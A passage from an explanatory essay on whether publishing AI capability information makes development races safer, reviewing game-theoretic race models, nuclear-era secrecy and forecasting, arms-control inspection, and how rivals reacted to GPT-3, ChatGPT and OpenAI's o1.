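Developers can also change enmity deliberately. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add to the race model a promise by every developer to donate a share of any enormous profits from AI, which makes losing less bad. Suppose developers pledge half and regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then has the same effect as an enmity of 0.625, and with public information the risk in the two-team example falls from 67% to about 49%. Bova and colleagues also found that firms would rarely want to abandon the promise after learning each other's capabilities.

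### When a lead does not guarantee victory

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of that set-up, with two states as the competitors, but makes the outcome uncertain. It adds a parameter called decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If *m* is the decisiveness and *d* is one state's lead in score, that state wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)).

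At decisiveness 0, a lead makes no difference and each side wins half the time. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning at decisiveness 5, 73% at 10 and 99% at 50. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when decisiveness is very low, neither state takes any risk, whatever it knows, because cutting corners hardly improves its chances of winning. As decisiveness rises, private information is at first the most dangerous. Public information becomes the most dangerous only at higher levels of decisiveness, and only for some combinations of enmity and capability. They also prove that, as in the earlier model, unknown information is always at least as safe as private information.

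They explain this by two opposite effects of disclosure. If states discover that they are far apart in capability, they compete less, but if they discover that they are close, they cut their precautions sharply to get ahead. Both effects were already present in the 2013 model, the first in the pair with capabilities 0.9 and 0.2 and the second in the pair with 0.9 and 0.8. Decisiveness changes the relative size of the two effects.

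Under public information, a race is most dangerous when two states know they are exactly equal. If the race is fully decisive, neither takes any precautions, because the slightest cut in safety wins the whole prize. If luck also plays a part, their equilibrium safety is 2 divided by the product of decisiveness and enmity, up to a limit of 1. At enmity 1, this gives a safety level of 0.2 at decisiveness 10, 0.4 at decisiveness 5 and full safety at decisiveness 2. So even a moderate amount of luck makes a close race much less dangerous. Under private information, the danger comes mainly from weak states. Their chances of winning change more slowly as decisiveness falls, so they also become careful more slowly.

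In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public information becomes riskier than private information at a decisiveness of 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 about 95%. People may disagree about whether that counts as highly decisive, but luck still plays a real part. The disadvantage of publishing does not keep growing with decisiveness. In a fully decisive race with the same enmity and maximum capability, the formulas give a risk of about 49% under both private and public information.

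The working paper *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* claims in its abstract that public information is worse than private information only when decisiveness is high. This is correct, but high decisiveness is not sufficient. The 2013 model is as decisive as a race can be, and public information is still safer in it when enmity and capability are low.

Whether AI developers should publish therefore depends partly on how decisive their race is, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in new fields, where progress depends on finding an idea that works, and high near the end of a race or in a well-understood field. By that standard, the AI race has probably become more decisive. If more computing power reliably produces better AI models, a developer can be fairly sure what extra effort will achieve. On the other hand, the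 formal models describe a race to one transformative system, and a lead on today's tests may be a poor predictor of who builds that system first.

Openness can also affect how decisive the race appears. A developer that publishes a confident forecast tells its rivals both where it stands and that progress is predictable. If they believe it, they have more reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress may add to the risk. Their warning applies to the half of Bostrom's definition that covers expected timelines, so publishing test scores could be safer than publishing predictions.

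### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In both models so far, only the winner's precautions matter. But real developers run tests during the race, and a losing team may also have an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore also model overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety levels. If the winner chose 0.8 and the loser 0.4, overall safety is 0.8 if only the winner's level counts and 0.6 if both count equally.

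The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share grows, whatever the states know. In the example with two teams, maximum capability 1, enmity 1 and unknown information, the risk rises from 50% to 75% if winner and loser count equally. A winner then bears only half the effect of its own carelessness, so each side has less reason to be careful, much as a country has less reason to cut its pollution if the wind carries half of it abroad. A larger loser's share also has an opposite effect if enmity is below 1. A weak state then has some reason to take care even when it expects to lose, because its own accident could spoil an outcome it finds tolerable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager write in a summary of their work that the harmful effect is stronger.

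When states learn that they are far apart, the leader becomes careful, but the laggard may not, which weakens part of the argument for disclosure. In the fully decisive version of the model, the laggard's safety level is the leader's multiplied by 1 minus enmity. At enmity 0.9, a state hopelessly behind a perfectly careful leader chooses a safety level of 0.1. This would be alarming only if the laggard could hurt people, for example by running dangerous tests. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which pairs of people played a race game with safe and unsafe moves, also gives reason to doubt that laggards become more careful.

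*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each competitor has its own independent chance of causing a disaster, so two developers that are each 90% safe are only 81% safe together. All competitors know each other's capabilities in this model, so it cannot show the effects of disclosure, but it does support the idea that close races are dangerous. When better performance makes safety much harder to achieve, a subsidy that helps a weaker competitor catch up makes both it and the stronger competitor less careful, and subsidizing the stronger one is safer. A subsidy so large that nobody else can compete also makes the race safe.

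### Races in which rivals can respond

Each team in these models makes one choice and cannot react to what its rivals do afterwards, so the models leave out one of the main reasons for wanting information, which is to check whether a rival is keeping its side of a bargain. Two models from 2026 include such checks. In both, developers might prefer to slow down together, and the question is whether they can observe each other well enough to do it.

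*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each advance their technology until they decide to stop permanently. The risk of disaster comes from advancing the more capable technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped. Firms can keep earning money from what they have built after they stop. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither advances past a certain point, provided that the risk eventually outweighs the extra profit. A firm at that point knows that its rival will see it stop and will then want to stop too.

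If firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, a firm that stops falls behind for a while, and the danger continues in the meantime. Below a certain speed of detection, racing forever is an equilibrium for both firms, and in this model that makes disaster certain. Secrecy can therefore cause a disaster that both firms would have preferred to avoid, and would have avoided if each could see what the other was doing.

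However, more transparency does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that suspect their rival might be the kind that never stops. If the firms trust each other very little, they always race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they might both stop at once or both race forever. Faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If both firms wait, neither stops. So a moderate improvement in transparency can eliminate the outcome in which both stop, and a larger one can restore it.

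Fudenberg and Koh's September model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), is more relevant to openness about capabilities. Each firm chooses from moment to moment how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm can develop AI at full speed, and the danger begins when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research. A firm that "paces" keeps level with safety research and relies on its rival to do the same. Both firms keep pacing because each threatens to start racing if it catches the other cheating.

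A firm's internal models become visible to its rival only when it deploys them, so it can build a lead before anybody notices that it has sped up. For example, suppose safety research slows both firms to half their top speed, and new capabilities stay hidden for nine months, the upper end of Kokotajlo's guess for frontier models. If one firm secretly goes to full speed, it gains a lead equal to four and a half months of full-speed work before its rival can react. Even if the rival then races as hard as it can, it does not catch up.

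Whether this temptation is strong enough to break the arrangement depends on the danger:

- If the risk of disaster is low, firms race however quickly they can see each other's progress.
- If it is intermediate, they can sustain pacing only if the delay is below a certain length.
- If it is high, they can sustain pacing with any delay, because self-preservation is enough.

Even in the last two cases, racing together remains an equilibrium when there is a delay, so openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. In their model, it matters whether the rival finds out, not whether the public does, so the model supports telling competitors, and possibly only competitors.

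That is nearly the reverse of the advice people usually take from the 2013 model, which is that secrecy towards competitors makes a race safer. The models differ in how a team can respond to information about its rivals. If the race is run once and a team can respond only by taking fewer precautions, learning that a rival is close makes it reckless, but if it can slow down, watch its rivals and respond to what they do, the same information can help sustain an agreement. Frontier developers interact repeatedly, which is more like the 2026 models, but a project close to a decisive breakthrough might treat the last few months as a single race.

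### Teams that choose what to reveal

The models above take secrecy and openness as given, but developers choose what to publish, and they choose for their own advantage. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms working on a two-stage project. Neither firm knows whether the first stage can be solved, and working on it costs money. A firm that solves it can announce the solution, which earns a reward but lets its rival start on the second stage too. It can also keep the solution secret and work on the second stage alone.

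In the equilibrium, a firm announces an early success, hides a later one, and gives up if it goes long enough without success. Early on, the rival is unlikely to quit soon, so hiding a success gains little and risks losing the reward. Later, the rival is more discouraged, so a firm that succeeds hides it in the hope that the rival will soon quit.

In this model, a firm can learn from its rival's silence. Suppose both firms initially think there is a 50% chance that the first stage is solvable, and that if it is, a firm takes a year on average to solve it. After a year of failure, a firm that knew only about its own work would lower its estimate to about 27%. If it also knew that its rival would have announced a success, the rival's silence would lower the estimate to about 12%. A firm that hides its success exploits this inference, since announcing it would raise the rival's estimate to 100%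 and keep the rival in the race.

This is an example of an existence proof, but the model can't isolate its effect because an announcement reveals the solution as well as the fact that one exists. Even if an announcement left out the method, a discouraged rival would learn from it that the problem is solvable. Song and Zhao note that in other models of patent races, firms reveal results for the opposite reason, to show their strength and persuade cautious rivals to leave.

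Voluntary disclosure gives outsiders a biased sample. Developers announce a success when they gain by doing so, and the firms in Song and Zhao's model stop disclosing just when their lead is most valuable. A government that relies on announcements to follow the race might conclude that progress had stalled.

### Uncertainty and a moratorium

Governments could also agree to stop. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose either to pause, which is safe, or to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. Unlike the 2013 model, theirs allows a state's loss from a catastrophe to exceed its gain from a safe victory. If that loss is large enough, pausing is in the state's interest.

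Roussel and colleagues find that a pause is possible under a wider range of conditions when states are less sure that superintelligence is possible. Suppose two equally capable states are bitter enemies. At the lower of the paper's two levels of uncertainty, its formulas imply that a state will match its rival's pause only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. At the higher level, that threshold is 0.8 times. The threshold for pausing while the rival races falls from about 8.9 times to 2.2.

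In the model, uncertainty means luck in who wins. It is the inverse of decisiveness, so doubling the uncertainty is the same as halving decisiveness. This finding is therefore not an argument against publishing impressive results, even though they make superintelligence look more achievable. The model does not separately represent what happens when states learn each other's capabilities. Following the 2013 paper, Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a moratorium easier, but they leave that to future work. The 2013 result often reverses when the assumptions change, so the conjecture needs a proof.

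### What the models leave out

Emery-Xu and colleagues advise readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own, and to check its assumptions against real races. Several of the omissions bear directly on Bostrom's argument.

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, a team's capability is fixed, so it can respond to new information only by changing its precautions. It cannot show investors a rival's results to raise more money and speed up, or drop out to save money when it learns it is far behind. Allowing these responses could make disclosure either more or less dangerous than it is in the models, and it is not obvious which effect would be larger.

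None of the models includes a government that can seize a project, so they leave out Bostrom's worry about expropriation. A developer that expects the state to take over a visible leader might hide its progress, or release results gradually to look less threatening. The prospect of a takeover could also make a race within one country less intense, because companies have less to lose from coming second if the same government will end up with the technology whichever company wins, much as under a windfall clause. Between countries, a takeover might raise enmity, because a rival state's victory is probably harder to accept than a foreign company's. These are guesses, and someone would have to build a model that includes such a government to see which effect is larger.

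The models also leave out any effect of news on safety research. In the 2013 model, teams simply give up speed for safety, and in Fudenberg and Koh's September model, safety improves at a fixed rate. Every calculation above therefore omits the main benefit that Bostrom expected from foresight. The September model does give some idea of how large that benefit could be, because faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. In a simple version with a constant risk of disaster above the safety threshold, the lowest risk at which firms can sustain pacing is proportional to the difference between the firms' top speed and the speed of safety research. If safety research went from half of top speed to 70%, that minimum would fall by 40%. Published results might well have such an effect if they brought in enough researchers, but the models cannot show whether they do.

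The models with public information assume that the information is accurate. A developer with a small lead would like its rival to believe that the lead is large, because the rival then has less reason to fight for first place. A developer that is behind may also exaggerate, to keep its investors and staff. If rivals learn to ignore such claims, the race becomes one with private information again, however much the companies publish. If rivals believe false claims, they may take risks to catch up with a developer that is not ahead.

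## Evidence from nuclear and other arms races

People who argue about secrecy in AI often cite the history of nuclear weapons. The United States dramatically demonstrated the atomic bomb in 1945, and both before and afterwards it raced against rivals who turned out to be far behind. But the comparison with AI holds only in part, because governments ran the nuclear programmes and a bomb took years and scarce materials to build.

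### The bomb as an existence proof

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) uses the term "idea hazard" for a general idea that creates a risk even if nobody supplies the details. He gives the nuclear bomb as an example and says that merely demonstrating a bomb could help others build one.

The Soviet programme seems to show that demonstrating a weapon can lead a rival to give its own version higher priority. After the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, Soviet leaders made the atomic bomb their first national priority, according to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a study based on Russian publications. They tested one on 29 August 1949.

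But Stalin knew about the American bomb project before Hiroshima. National Geographic's *Oppenheimer* notes that he was already aware of it, and had a programme of his own, when President Truman told him about the new weapon at Potsdam in July. Soviet physicists had begun theoretical work midway through the war, as the historian Michael Gordin explains in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Hiroshima proved to the Soviets that the bomb worked and gave them a strong reason to hurry.

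The Soviets also had help with the method. On 12 August 1945, the US government issued the *Smyth Report*, Henry Smyth's official account of how it had made the bomb. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, civilian scientists wanted citizens to have the facts, while the army wanted to set limits on what anyone could say. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, let the report reveal which ways of producing bomb material had worked, because he thought people could easily learn that from the newspapers. He was more concerned about the details. Critics objected that anyone who followed the general outline would discover the details along the way.

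The first edition of the report mentioned an unforeseen "poisoning" effect, in which by-products of fission nearly stopped the American reactors from running. That sentence was cut from the second edition. Soviet translators worked mainly from the second edition, but they compared it with the first and put the sentence back. Bostrom warns that clumsy concealment can draw attention to what it is meant to hide, and Wellerstein sees the deletion as an example. An AI developer that published a test result and then withdrew it would run the same risk.

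Spies gave the Soviets far more, and their first bomb closely copied the American plutonium design. Even so, the historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. American scientists had also expected the Soviets to get the bomb once its existence became known, "with or without espionage", as the Federation of American Scientists later put it.

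All this makes 1945 a poor test of openness about capabilities. Within a week, Soviet leaders saw a demonstration, faced a new military threat and could read an outline of the method, so nobody can tell how much the demonstration alone influenced them. The information also didn't make them especially fast. They took four years after Hiroshima to build a bomb, while the Manhattan Project had taken three and a half, and Gordin notes that no country since has done it faster than the Americans. One obstacle was uranium. A demonstration can persuade a rival to try but doesn't supply the materials, and Groves had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium.

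A leading AI company that sees a competitor's result usually already has chips, data and staff, and may need only months to match it. Proof that something can be built could therefore matter more in AI than it did for nuclear weapons in 1945, although a test score is much easier to doubt than the destruction of a city.

News of a rival's plan can prompt research even before anyone knows how to carry it out. Soon after the Second World War, when nobody yet knew how to build a hydrogen bomb, Soviet officials heard reports of an American "superbomb". They sent someone to ask the Danish physicist Niels Bohr whether the reports were true, and he was doubtful, according to Atomic Archive's *Bohr's Opinion and the Technical Council of the Special Committee*. The officials kept their main effort on the atomic bomb, but Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, recruited several scientists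 to study whether lighter elements could release energy too.

### Forecasting the Soviet bomb

American officials needed to know how long their nuclear monopoly would last. This was easier to forecast than advanced AI, since it concerned one country and a technology the United States had already built, but nearly everyone overestimated it. Groves gave three different estimates in three months of 1945, the last being 15 to 20 years if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy. In 1946, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years. In September 1948, the CIA said the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviets tested one in August 1949.

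Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates of the time the Soviets would need to build a bomb. Groves knew about the uranium shortage and the difficulty of the engineering, and these did slow the Soviets down more than anything else. But he did not expect Stalin to devote a ruined economy to building a bomb however much civilians suffered. This limits the argument that openness improves foresight, because publishing more about the American programme could have taught outsiders how hard a bomb was to build, but not how much Stalin would sacrifice to get one.

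Secrecy also stopped American agencies from pooling what they knew, and each could find data to support the forecast that suited it. The Air Force, which would deliver nuclear weapons, expected a Soviet bomb soon. The Navy, which may have feared becoming obsolete, expected it much later. Forecasters seldom said whether they meant a first test, a working factory or a stockpile, and people who said in 1945 that a Soviet bomb was five years away were still saying so in 1949. Gordin sees similar problems in forecasts of AGI, with corporate secrecy in place of military secrecy.

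The Soviet government's voluntary disclosures were an unreliable guide to its nuclear capabilities. In November 1947, before it had a bomb, its foreign minister hinted that it already had the secret of the bomb, which might deter an American attack. Once it did have one, it kept quiet, because the news might provoke an attack before it could build up a stockpile. The Americans found out by detecting traces of the test explosion.

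### Races against imaginary leaders

In the simplest race models, a team becomes reckless when it learns that a rival is close, but the Manhattan Project began because scientists did not know how close their rival was. In the Franck Report of June 1945, reprinted in part by the gallery GRIMM, some of them recalled living "in constant apprehension" of a German bomb until the last day of the war in Europe. According to Henry Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, an article from the CIA's archives, German scientists had little official support and ended the war just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Americans had achieved one in December 1942.

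If the Allies had known this earlier, they might have felt less need to hurry. But the Germans were also ignorant of the Allies' progress. Restricted Data quotes a German scientist who remembered that when Hermann Göring's adjutant asked him whether the Americans could already have an atomic bomb, he said it was extremely unlikely. Ignorance made the Allies race, but a German government that knew the truth might have put far more into its own programme.

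The Manhattan Project continued even after the Allies got better information about Germany's bomb program. In late 1944, Allied investigators captured papers in Strasbourg that indicated Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost the only person to leave the project for that reason.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was another race against an exaggerated rival. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence judged in 1958 that the Soviets could have 500 by 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the claim that the United States was falling behind. In August 1960, American spy satellites began photographing large areas that aircraft had missed, and by September 1961 analysts had cut their estimate to 10 to 25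 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

More announcements from Moscow would have made the mistake worse. The Americans corrected it with a measurement that the Soviets could not control. By then, however, the American build-up had its own supporters, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 an American official publicly declared that the United States was well ahead. Some historians think the statement helped push Khrushchev to place missiles in Cuba the following year as a quick way to catch up. If so, accurate public information helped push the weaker side into a very dangerous risk.

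Outside testing could correct an AI developer's exaggerated claims, as satellite photographs corrected Khrushchev's claims about Soviet missiles, but the testing would have to happen before rivals committed their money.

### When the state takes control

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, passed a year after Hiroshima, looks like the takeover that Bostrom feared. A new Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissile material and nearly all the plants that produced it. Nobody could patent an atomic weapon. The Act also made information about designing bombs or producing their fuel secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out independently.

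But the government had paid for and run the Manhattan Project, so there was little private industry to seize. The government first became involved because of a private warning. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one.

Publicity had more effect on the form of state control. The War Department supported a bill that would have given military officers a large role in atomic energy. Scientists campaigned against it, and Congress chose a civilian commission instead. The scientists could not have run this campaign if the bomb had still been secret.

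The state also pressured outsiders. Physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had not worked on the bomb, held seminars to understand the physics behind the Smyth Report and submitted a book in 1946. According to the Princeton Alumni Weekly, security concerns delayed its publication until 1948. Officials persuaded the physicists to leave out implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the plutonium with explosives. The 1946 Act also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, a wartime partner, which was one reason Britain decided to build its own bomb.

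The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to individual inventions. The patent office shows applications to defence agencies, and if an agency objects, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The inventor still owns it and can claim compensation, so this is milder than nationalization. In recent years, more than 5,000 of these secrecy orders have been in force at once.

Telling the government about an invention, not telling the public, brings an inventor under this law. So an AI developer that discloses its capabilities only to officials still risks expropriation, and may make a quiet takeover easier. Publicity can even help the owner. In 1978, the government withdrew secrecy orders on two encryption devices after their inventors protested publicly. But no company had built something as important as the bomb with its own money, so neither Act shows what a government would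 do about one that had.

### Why rivals do not simply check

If false beliefs drive arms races, rivals could in principle correct them by allowing inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom do this because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also show an enemy where to strike. An agreement needs a level of inspection that satisfies one side without endangering the other, and sometimes no such level exists.

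In their model, a state that has promised not to arm might do so secretly. Suppose being caught is worth 0 to that state, keeping the agreement is worth 10, and arming successfully is worth 40. An attempt takes 1 off the payoff, whatever the outcome, and has a 20% chance of success. Cheating then yields an average of 7 (0.2 × 40 − 1), plus 10 whenever the attempt fails undetected and the agreement survives. It is unattractive only if it ends the agreement at least 70% of the time. A successful attempt always ends the agreement because the new weapons become obvious, so the other side must catch at least 62.5% of failed attempts (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.7). If inspections at that level would reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, the two sides cannot agree.

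Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors who wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office responsible for hiding weapons. That office also protected Saddam, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

Weakness can also be a reason for secrecy. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed that its military stocks were dangerously low, and France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise of protection. The great powers did manage to limit large warships without inspectors, because these ships took years to build and were almost impossible to hide.

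Better inspection methods can sometimes make it possible to check compliance without exposing military secrets. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of a banned type, without revealing technical details of permitted missiles.

Coe and Vaynman rely heavily on what officials said about the dangers of inspection, but those officials may have had other reasons to object. In the 1980s, for example, Soviet political leaders decided that their military was mostly trying to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence.

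An AI company can publish a test score without revealing much that would help an attacker, but proving that it has no stronger model hidden away is much harder. An inspector would have to examine its computers and training runs, and could learn its methods by doing so. According to *Dual Use Deception*, states need more monitoring when they cannot easily distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and monitoring exposes more when the technology is closely tied to the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Both conditions apply to AI. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, much as spies could watch a shipyard, but a finished model is a file that people can copy quickly. The number of models is also a poor guide to what they can do.

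### Ambiguity and selective disclosure

Secrecy can reduce arming. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström model a small state that refuses inspections, so that a stronger state cannot tell whether it has weapons of mass destruction. This doubt can deter an attack even if the small state has no weapons. For example, if the stronger state attacks only when it thinks the chance of weapons is below 20%, a small state that seems 30% likely to have them is safe without building any. Inspections would remove this protection and give the small state a reason to arm.

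Many people thought Saddam was bluffing in this way to deter Iran, but Coe and Vaynman cite research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for it. A similar effect is possible in AI. A company may feel able to take its time if its investors suspect it has a strong unreleased model, but it could rush if a public ranking shows it is behind.

States also reveal capabilities deliberately. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, note that a weapon cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it, but some weapons stop working once the enemy knows about them. In the 1960s, the United States could track Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, who took countermeasures, and the Americans took years to recover part of the ability. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long conclude that states are more likely to reveal a capability if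 they could replace it and if they doubt the enemy could counter it.

A state can also reveal what a weapon does without revealing how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets learn that the technology worked but fed them false information about the details. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, likewise recommends revealing the capability and concealing the technical data. This is openness about capabilities in Bostrom's sense, but it aims to influence a rival rather than inform the public. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, adds that a state may disclose a capability to make competitors waste money defending against something they only partly understand. So governments' disclosures can be as biased a sample as companies' announcements.

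By Green and Long's criteria, a government would probably conceal an AI system that finds flaws in software, because software makers can fix the flaws once they know about them. People who use the software want the system disclosed so that the flaws get fixed. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with organisations that maintain important software, but a military project with the same model might have kept it secret.

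### Does secrecy damage the projects it protects?

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that countries that rely on secrecy eventually fall behind. Outside experts can't point out a secret project's mistakes or help settle its internal disputes, so the most powerful person tends to win the argument. Secrecy also hides waste and corruption. Kantrowitz thought the damage grows with time. People trained in open science can do excellent work in secret for a few years, which would explain the Manhattan Project, but the institution slowly loses the habits that made such work possible.

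He gives few examples, and it is not clear that secret institutions get steadily worse. The US National Security Agency has worked in secret since 1952, and it knew about differential cryptanalysis, an important way of attacking codes, years before academics published it. Private companies also develop many products in secret without obvious decay. Secrecy would be much easier to accept if its harm stayed constant than if it grew.

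However, companies eventually have to sell their products to customers, who complain when the products don't work. Similarly, Holmes argues that weapons may perform badly in war if secrecy has prevented their users from practising with them under realistic conditions. An AI developer that keeps its best model for internal use also loses the chance to learn from outside users. The loss is probably greatest for safety, where Bostrom thought developers fool themselves most easily.

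## How rival developers and investors have responded to capability news

AI developers announce results so often that their rivals' reactions can be dated. Several rivals sped up, or released something similar, soon after a competitor's striking result. It is much harder to tell whether the published result caused this, because one announcement can affect a rival in four ways.

News of a new capability can prove to rivals that it is possible, so that they commit staff and computers to it. It can also hint at the method and attract money and attention, either to the developer or to the whole field. If the developer also releases the model, rivals can study it and train their own models on its outputs. A developer that publishes only test scores still provides proof, publicity and perhaps a hint about the method, but rivals can't study the model or train on its outputs.

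Release dates are weak evidence of whether a developer gave up safety for speed. A rival that releases a model sooner may have skipped tests, bought more chips, or moved people from other projects, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

### GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 28 May 2020. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier studied how GPT-3 and eight similar models came about. DeepMind finished training a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta published OPT-175B, a deliberate replica of GPT-3 of about the same quality, 23 months after the paper.

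Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of one to eighteen months. Trends in computing power and one researcher's opinion suggested that people would have expected a model using that much computing power eleven months later than GPT-3 arrived. He lowered the figure to six partly because interest in large language models had been growing since about 2018. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, also told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but probably not a surprise to researchers at the cutting edge.

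The best direct evidence of cause comes from Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher who worked on Gopher. He told Cottier that DeepMind had already started to scale up language models, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier admits that he knew almost nothing about the two laboratories' plans at the time, so six months is an informed guess and not a measurement. If it is right, it is a large effect. A leader with a nine-month lead over its rival would have only three months left, too little for the six-month safety pause in the earlier example. (People disagree about how much this matters, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers such acceleration tolerable.)

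Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing power and free training software. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers, but in his view they didn't know how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. Anyone who learned GPT-3's size and scores learned that such a model was possible and also most of the method, which was to take a known design and make it much bigger.

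OpenAI deliberately made the GPT-3 paper dull and published it without the usual blog post. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of their eventual peak for six weeks, then rose sharply in mid-July after people with early access to the model posted demonstrations on Twitter. The most popular one showed it writing working software. The public excitement therefore came from people using the model rather than from its published scores. Cottier could not separate the effects of the paper, the excitement and whatever insiders at other laboratories already knew.

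The news did less for developers without much money, because proof that something works is most useful to rivals that could already have done it. Cottier estimates that the computing power for GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, and he was 85% confident that no university, state laboratory or very small company had built a comparable model on its own within two years. EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers, tried to copy GPT-3 with free computing power from CoreWeave, a cloud company, but could not get enough to finish.

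### ChatGPT and Google

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a short blog post and no table of test scores. The model belonged to a series that OpenAI had trained by early that year, and developers could already pay to use closely related models. Specialists learned little from the release about what language models could do, but when a million people signed up within five days, everyone learned that the public wanted to talk to one.

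Google's managers declared a "code red" in December 2022. The company announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Google already knew that such a chatbot was possible, because it had demonstrated LaMDA, a model built for conversation, in May 2021. Cottier counts LaMDA's underlying language model among those similar to GPT-3. Google had held LaMDA back, partly because a chatbot that made things up could damage its reputation.

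ChatGPT therefore changed Google's willingness to release a chatbot more than its ability to build one. This is closer to giving up caution for speed than anything in the GPT-3 case. Bard made a factual error about a space telescope in its first advertisement, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Some Google employees called the launch rushed. But Google was responding to a popular product that threatened its search business. If OpenAI had published the same model's scores and kept the model to itself, Google would have had much less reason to hurry.

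The publicity also brought money, much of it to the developer already ahead. Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI in January 2023, reportedly worth $10 billion. An announcement that brings the leader more money can lengthen its lead, but it can also persuade other investors to fund competitors. In most of the formal models, a longer lead makes a race safer. The net effect depends on who raises more and how well they spend it.

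### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1, and back

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through many intermediate steps before it answers. The announcement included graphs showing that the model's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and with more time to think. OpenAI hid the raw steps from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, with its weights and a paper on the method.

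*How far behind are open models?* puts R1 4.3 months behind o1-preview, based on when each first crossed a certain test threshold. The true gap may be smaller, according to the same analysis, because the first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky result, and closed models get more chances at one if testers run more of them.

All four channels could have contributed. DeepSeek's paper credits o1 with being the first to improve results by lengthening the model's reasoning, and compares its own results with o1's, so DeepSeek was certainly paying attention. OpenAI's graphs were a strong hint about what to try. OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data included text written by those models.

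However, DeepSeek had published a mathematics model trained with reinforcement learning in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, and it later used the same algorithm to train R1. So it might have developed R1 even without OpenAI's announcement, but later. No published estimate of that delay is as careful as Cottier's for GPT-3.

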